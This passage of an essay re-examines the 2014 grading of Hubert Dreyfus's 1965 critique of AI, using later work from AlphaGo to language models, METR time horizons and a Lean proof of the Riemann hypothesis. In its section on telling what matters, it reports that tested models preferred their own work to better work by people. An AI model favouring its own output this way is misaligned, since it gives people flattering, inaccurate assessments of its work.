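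But the two texts are ten years apart. The Dartmouth group made its forecasts before there was much AI research to learn from, while Dreyfus could draw on a decade of results and missed deadlines. It would be fairer to compare him with an insider who had seen much of the same evidence, and he quotes one (p. 83). Paul Armer, the man at RAND who had expected an impartial critic, had argued that even if machines had some upper limit, nothing showed that it was close to what they could already do. Dreyfus replied that the limit was near, but Armer was right about that.

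### The two lessons

The graders drew two lessons. The first is that people should be less certain. The computer scientists of 1965 should at least have accepted that Dreyfus might be right about some things, and watched whether the cycle of success and stalling continued. It did continue, according to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), which says the pattern he identified "proved recurrent". The lesson is sound, and the researchers could have followed it with very little effort.

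The other lesson is that philosophers' "meta-analytical skills" can contribute useful ideas to AI. The evidence for this is weaker. Dreyfus's philosophical training probably helped him notice how much people do without following rules, but comparing forecasts with outcomes doesn't require that training. Similarly, a reader on the discussion site LessWrong, where Armstrong posted the case study as *AI prediction case study 2*, argued that spotting errors such as naive extrapolation and over-optimistic planning belongs to cognitive science.

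### Checking the quotations

The graders' longest quotation from Dreyfus misrepresents him slightly. In the original (p. 85), Dreyfus asks what can be done now if machines for handling everyday information must be entirely different from digital computers. He answers, "Nothing directly toward building machines which will be intelligent." In the next sentence, he recommends cooperation between people and digital computers in the short run, and nondigital machines "only in the long run".

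The graders' version starts after the "if", changes "will be intelligent" to "can be intelligent", and replaces the short-run advice with an ellipsis. Changing "will" to "can" turns a remark about what to do next into something closer to a claim about what is possible. Omitting the advice matters more, because it contains the only use for digital computers that the passage recommends. White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, a memorial article about the same projections, includes that advice in his abstract. The graders also left out a concession further down the page, where Dreyfus says that people who prefer some concrete results to none, and want to carry on with AI in the meantime, "cannot be refuted".

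Dreyfus would still look overconfident if the quotation were corrected, because he states flatly in his summary that significant progress in two of his four areas must await a different kind of computer. The graders' other quotation errs in his favour. They used the hedged "may be near" from page 64 instead of the firmer "is near" from page 84, which would have supported their charge better. The two slips misrepresent how dogmatic he was in opposite directions, so carelessness is a better explanation than bias.

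### Was Dreyfus an expert?

The graders called Dreyfus an "intelligent outsider". They found "absolutely nothing" in his background to suggest familiarity with AI, and nothing to suggest specific expertise in theories of mind and consciousness.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh were roughly right about Dreyfus's background in AI. He was not a programmer, and he learned about the field from reading, from his brother and from his time at RAND. Papert would have disagreed even with their remark that Dreyfus seemed very knowledgeable about AI. He wrote that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and that Dreyfus classed some programs a beginner could write as impossible.

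The 2014 paper was wrong about consciousness, since Dreyfus had written his doctorate on phenomenology, which is largely about conscious experience. He drew on this training in his 1965 paper, using the phenomenologist Aron Gurwitsch to argue that seeing a thing as a certain kind of object is different from classifying it as an example of that kind (pp. 40–41). A footnote cites Maurice Merleau-Ponty for the idea that intelligent behaviour might require a body, which Dreyfus mentions but does not defend (p. 59). His opponents knew about this background, and Papert complained that humanities departments were filling up with "phenomenologists" who assured people that computers would never encroach on what is uniquely human.

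Dreyfus's expertise in describing human experience was relevant to much of what the graders praised, such as the role of context and of cues that people don't consciously notice. Many engineers would have objected that describing experience well does not make someone an authority on the mechanisms that produce it. A better label would be expert judgement about human experience combined with non-expert judgement about computers. It would also fit the results, because Dreyfus did best when describing what people do and worst when saying what machines could never do.

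### Right for how long?

Some of the graders' praise and criticism seem to contradict each other. The graders praised Dreyfus for claiming that computers could not deal with ambiguity, then cited Watson's victory in "a linguistically ambiguous arena" as evidence against him. They praised him for saying that decent chess computers were a long way off, without mentioning that MacHack was playing creditable amateur chess within two years.

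Most of the conflict disappears once each claim has a time limit. Here are three chess predictions that someone might have taken from the 1965 paper, each starting in December 1965. None is a quotation.

| Prediction | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 32 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program will play creditable amateur tournament chess | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
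| No program will reach master strength | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| No program will beat the world champion in a match | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

The prediction that no computer would become chess champion was correct after ten years, the period Simon had chosen for the opposite prediction in 1957. It was still correct after 31 years. After 32 years it was wrong because Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, although the prediction and the reasons for it had not changed.

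Dreyfus did not say what period his predictions covered, and the graders did not choose one. They mostly had the years soon after 1965 in mind when they praised him, but 2013 when they criticised him. He deserves the credit for chess only if "decent" means master strength rather than the level of an ordinary tournament player.

So "prescient but overconfident" partly restates that an undated claim held for a few decades and then failed. That is still useful to know, because Dreyfus's critique would have been a good guide for someone deciding in 1965 whether to fund machine translation for five years, but would have badly misled someone planning for fifty.

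### The naysayer objection

No scholarly discussion of the Dreyfus case study has turned up. White does not list the 2014 paper among his references. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, cites Armstrong's work only for the general point that most attempts to forecast AI have not been very effective. The best criticism is in the LessWrong discussion.

One commenter there called Dreyfus "a professional naysayer" who had nothing to teach forecasters. The commenter had once taken a machine learning class in which students wrote programs to sort items into two groups, A and B. About 75% of the items belonged to A, so a program that always answered "A" would be right about 75% of the time without learning anything. The commenter thought Dreyfus was usually right for a similar reason, because he answered "never" to anything that was not trivially possible, and most bold predictions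 about AI don't come true on time. The commenter thought forecasters should be judged by their record over many predictions, however eloquent they had been about one.

Armstrong replied that he did not consider Dreyfus a good prophet in general. He was interested in the 1965 paper because it had made correct predictions, and explained them correctly, when most experts disagreed. He asked whether a better method could have let those experts recognise that the paper was right. He answered that outsiders are sometimes right, and that giving specific examples, breaking the problem into parts and understanding the subject well are weak signs of a good prediction.

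Armstrong's reply is convincing about the explanations, because Dreyfus could give reasons why translation would be harder than checkers, which a program that always answers "A" cannot do. The reply is less convincing about forecasting skill, because one paper is too small a sample. The whole field is short of data, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, still lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

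Dreyfus also predicted some successes, which answers the objection that he was just a naysayer better than anything said in the discussion. He expected further progress in simple formal problems, although most of his examples were things that programs could already do. More impressively, he predicted that a chess player working with a machine would be formidable, which came true decades later. This forecast was part of his advice on cooperation, which the graders cut from their quotation, so they left out some of the best evidence against the objection.

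Another participant suggested testing "never" by dividing it into fixed periods and comparing each with the assumption that nothing will happen for a set number of years. Ilya Shpitser objected that "never" is already testable, since a single counterexample refutes it, and the participant later agreed that the suggestion had made no sense. The participant gave up too easily, because fixed periods also show how long "never" was a good guide, which is what the chess table measures.

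A reader raised a different objection under Armstrong's announcement of the preprint, pointing out that people remember outsiders who turn out to be right and experts who turn out to be spectacularly wrong, but forget cautious experts and mistaken outsiders. A study of famous predictions will therefore tend to find that experts are overconfident and that outsiders deserve more attention. Armstrong called this a "very valid point", but replied that overconfidence also shows up where this selection isn't a problem, such as in polls at conferences. That evidence supports the finding about overconfidence, but it doesn't show how often an outsider like Dreyfus turns out to be right, which would require a list of the outsiders whom everyone has forgotten.

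## How the grade has held up since 2014

Computers have now mastered, or nearly mastered, most of the activities that Dreyfus thought were beyond them, mainly with programs that learn from examples. This strengthens the graders' charge that he was overconfident about digital computers, but it also supports much of what he wrote about hand-written rules.

### Go and distorted patterns

Dreyfus listed go alongside chess as an uncomputable game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by 4 to 1. Its programmers had trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could often predict the next move. AlphaGo then played against itself and learned to estimate who would win from a given position. It used both predictions to choose which moves to examine, so it picked out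 the promising part of the board before counting out sequences of moves, which Dreyfus had thought only people could do.

A year later DeepMind built a version that was given only the rules and learned entirely by playing itself. It won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. But Go programs still don't evaluate the board as people do. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program by slowly surrounding one of its large groups of stones, a plan that most club players would have noticed.

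Dreyfus put recognising distorted patterns in his "totally intractable" category. For years websites asked visitors to read warped letters to prove they were human, because programs were bad at it. In April 2014, a month before the date on the graders' paper, Google reported that a neural network could read the hardest of its own warped-letter puzzles more than 99% of the time. In 2021 researchers in Tübingen tested 52 networks and 90 people on blurred, noisy and otherwise altered pictures. The best networks matched or beat the people on most sets of pictures, though the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The networks also tended to make different mistakes from the people, which fits Dreyfus's view that the two work differently.

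### Translation and ambiguous sentences

Google moved its translation service from stored phrases to neural networks in 2016. Large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, have since overtaken most specialised translation programs. In 2024 the organisers of the main annual comparison of machine translation (MT) systems called their report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet", and models have improved a lot since then. Some translations still need a human editor, but the task is clearly not totally intractable.

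Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen is no longer a fair test, because so many books and articles discuss it that any large model's training data probably includes the answer. Hector Levesque proposed a better test in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose blocks program Dreyfus had criticised. One of its sentences is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to work out what "it" refers to, and changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. As in Bar-Hillel's sentence, grammar doesn't settle the meaning, and the reader needs to know that an object must be smaller than its container.

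Bar-Hillel had said that no imaginable program could settle such a question. The best entrant in a 2016 competition got 58% of them right, little better than guessing. By 2019 researchers had reached 90% with a language model trained on similar sentences. Some of that score came from stray word associations, which often gave the answer away. The same researchers made a harder set with many of these clues filtered out, on which the model scored 79% and people 94%. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 on the harder set in 2023.

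### The Riemann hypothesis

Dreyfus also expected little progress on theorems in undecidable branches of mathematics, which include number theory. Undecidability rules out a general procedure, but not a proof of a particular theorem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 (the 2014 paper gives 1885) and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

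The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Mathematicians will need longer to understand it. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

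In Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the work began much like the partnership Dreyfus recommended. Alpöge steered it towards a promising analogy with a simpler problem, and Claude continued from there. But Claude also supplied ideas. Alpöge singles out its suggestion for how long a chain of constructions in the argument should be, which he expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". A human guide is not always necessary. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report contrasting Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

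The 2014 paper used the Riemann hypothesis to distinguish "grind", where enough hard work will reach the goal, from "insight", which needs unexpected ideas. Armstrong and colleagues asked how anyone would predict when the hypothesis would be solved. They argued that if building AI also required insight, predicted dates for it should have much wider error bars.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh were right that the date was hard to foresee. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described Claude's attempt on the hypothesis, which failed but improved a related result. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still in the 2040s in July and was about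 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still much later than 2026.

### How a computer can manage without the rules

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one as a language model, a program feeds it a stretch of text and hides the next word. The network turns the earlier words into numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the probability of the actual next word, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

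The network represents "pen" as a list of numbers, and each stage of the calculation changes that list according to the words nearby. After training, the list differs between a text about a toy box and one about ink because that difference helped the network predict what came next in similar texts, so nobody had to program in the size of a playpen.

This avoids Dreyfus's objection about searching an endless list of facts, because a network has no list to search. Training spreads what the network learns across its weights, and the network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each word however many facts the training text contained. Training also ends his regress of programs for picking out the relevant facts, because the training program changes weights that make predictions worse by responding to the wrong cues.

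A digital computer running a neural network still handles separate, unambiguous items by strict rules, as Dreyfus said it must. But these are rules of arithmetic, and contain nothing about pens or boxes. A computer can therefore calculate by rules without having any rules for the task, which is close to the distinction Dreyfus drew with his example of the chemical solution. Such a computer is also fairly close to the pattern-based machine that Shannon asked for, which Dreyfus thought would have to be nondigital.

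### Sorting the credits again

Many of the points for which the graders praised or faulted Dreyfus combine a claim about hand-written rules with one about digital computers in general, and the two claims have held up very differently.

| Point in the 2014 paper | As a claim about hand-written rules | As a claim about digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Computers cannot deal with ambiguous language | Supported | Refuted |
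| Recognising objects depends on context and unconscious processes | Supported, since learned recognition overtook hand-written methods | Refuted, if it means that computers cannot recognise objects well |
| Decent chess computers are a long way off | Mostly wrong, since hand-written scoring and fast search were enough for Deep Blue | Refuted |
| The boundary may be near | Roughly right for everyday language and vision | Refuted |

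The best evidence for the middle column is probably Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand. It was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. Cyc's staff entered millions of items over several decades, but the system never achieved the general understanding Lenat wanted. Language models came much closer without anyone entering the facts. This doesn't prove that hand-written rules could never have worked, though few researchers would now expect them to.

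Chess is the exception, but even there the developers of Stockfish, the leading chess program, added a neural network that had learned to judge positions in 2020 and removed their hand-written scoring formula in 2023. Rules remain very useful for checking. Mathematicians could trust a proof that none of them had read because the proof checker Lean follows strict rules throughout.

Some of the credits the graders gave Dreyfus, such as the one for criticising computer models of human thought, do not fit the table because they are about people.

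### Do language models refute Dreyfus?

Martin and Williams think Dreyfus would have had to revise his critique, because language models, like Deep Blue's extended book, get experts' skill from the records those experts leave behind.

But Martin and Williams describe ChatGPT as one part of an "extended-mind cyborg", in which people write and select the training text and then the prompts. They argue that neither people nor ChatGPT could produce the results alone. On this view, Dreyfus was still right that the original skill was human and went beyond rules.

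That is a fair description of how language models start out. It is weaker as a claim about the limits of computers, because DeepMind's second go program played better than its first without learning from any human games. Companies also train language models by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, which a computer can check, and this can take a model beyond human examples. People also learn their language and most of their knowledge from other people. Martin and Williams reported in 2025 that deductive logic did not seem to be ChatGPT's strongest suit, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made that observation out of date.

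Schuering and Schmid (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, defend more of Dreyfus's position. They conclude that hybrid systems, which combine learning with hand-written knowledge, have come closer to disproving him but have not done so. For example, a driverless car would usually hit a pole to avoid a person, which looks like ethical reasoning, but they argue that the car only carries out a choice its designers programmed. They also argue that hybrid systems display the abilities Dreyfus discussed in an "almost imposter-type way".

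Schuering and Schmid draw mostly on Dreyfus's later books. They assess him on emotions and moral reasoning, whereas his 1965 forecast was about game playing, theorem proving, translation and pattern recognition. Their argument also makes his claim very hard to refute. If a system's performance never counts because the system lacks real understanding, the claim no longer predicts that the system will fail at any task. They acknowledge part of this problem when they call his statements "open-ended". The 2014 graders were looking for falsifiable claims, and language models count against Dreyfus on those.

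A defender of Dreyfus can also argue that intelligence depends on having a body. Schuering and Schmid summarise the philosopher John Haugeland's view that intelligence resides in bodies acting in human situations, so relevance depends on being in such a situation. Lenat's counterexample was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and had never used her hands, but had learned much from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied in the 1992 edition of his book that she still had a body with a front and a back, and feelings of her own.

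Language models are a harder case for Dreyfus, because they have no body and can still correctly answer that a large trophy won't fit in a small suitcase. This refutes the idea that a program needs a body to answer such questions. It doesn't show that models understand size as people do, and the people who wrote the training text all had bodies. His argument about the body matters more for robots, which have to act in the physical world, than for the activities in his table. He mentioned the body only briefly in 1965, so it should have little effect on the grade.

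### Telling what matters

The best current evidence for Dreyfus concerns the ability to tell the essential from the inessential. The research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

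METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found something similar. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Dreyfus would have recognised these failures, but they don't look like a fixed limit. The two leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks in October, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), and Anthropic's best model scored about 82% in November. Progress was uneven, as OpenAI's newer model still scored 65% that month. A simpler explanation for the failures than the nature of digital computers is that training by reward works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody has an automatic check for whether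 a report emphasises the right finding. If that explanation is correct, better ways of marking such work should narrow the gap.

### Watching for the next stall

The graders advised watching for cycles of success and stalling. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described a similar pattern of repeated swings between optimism and disappointment in AI, though nothing suggests that she got the idea from them. She cited Dreyfus's warning against treating a first success as a first step towards general intelligence, and named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than people expected.

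All three were late when she wrote, so the cycle was a good description of the past, but it was a worse guide to what came next. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and by 2025 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Anyone who read her paper as a forecast of another general stall would have been badly wrong, although she gave no date for one.

Papert had complained that Dreyfus never said how to measure progress. METR now offers one measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. By this measure, progress has sped up rather than stalled. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the time horizon's doubling time at roughly 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,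 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found a doubling time of about 110 days on mostly software tasks. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

The trend seems reliable, but the exact horizons are less so. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to finish the tasks. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

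Anyone who applied the graders' advice to these measurements would have seen that the stall had not come. The advice fails only if people assume that every success must soon lead to a stall. It would be more useful if people chose a test in advance, such as whether the doubling time lengthens for a full year. Tasks that depend on judgement would need a separate test, because a stall in those tasks could go unnoticed while software scores kept rising.
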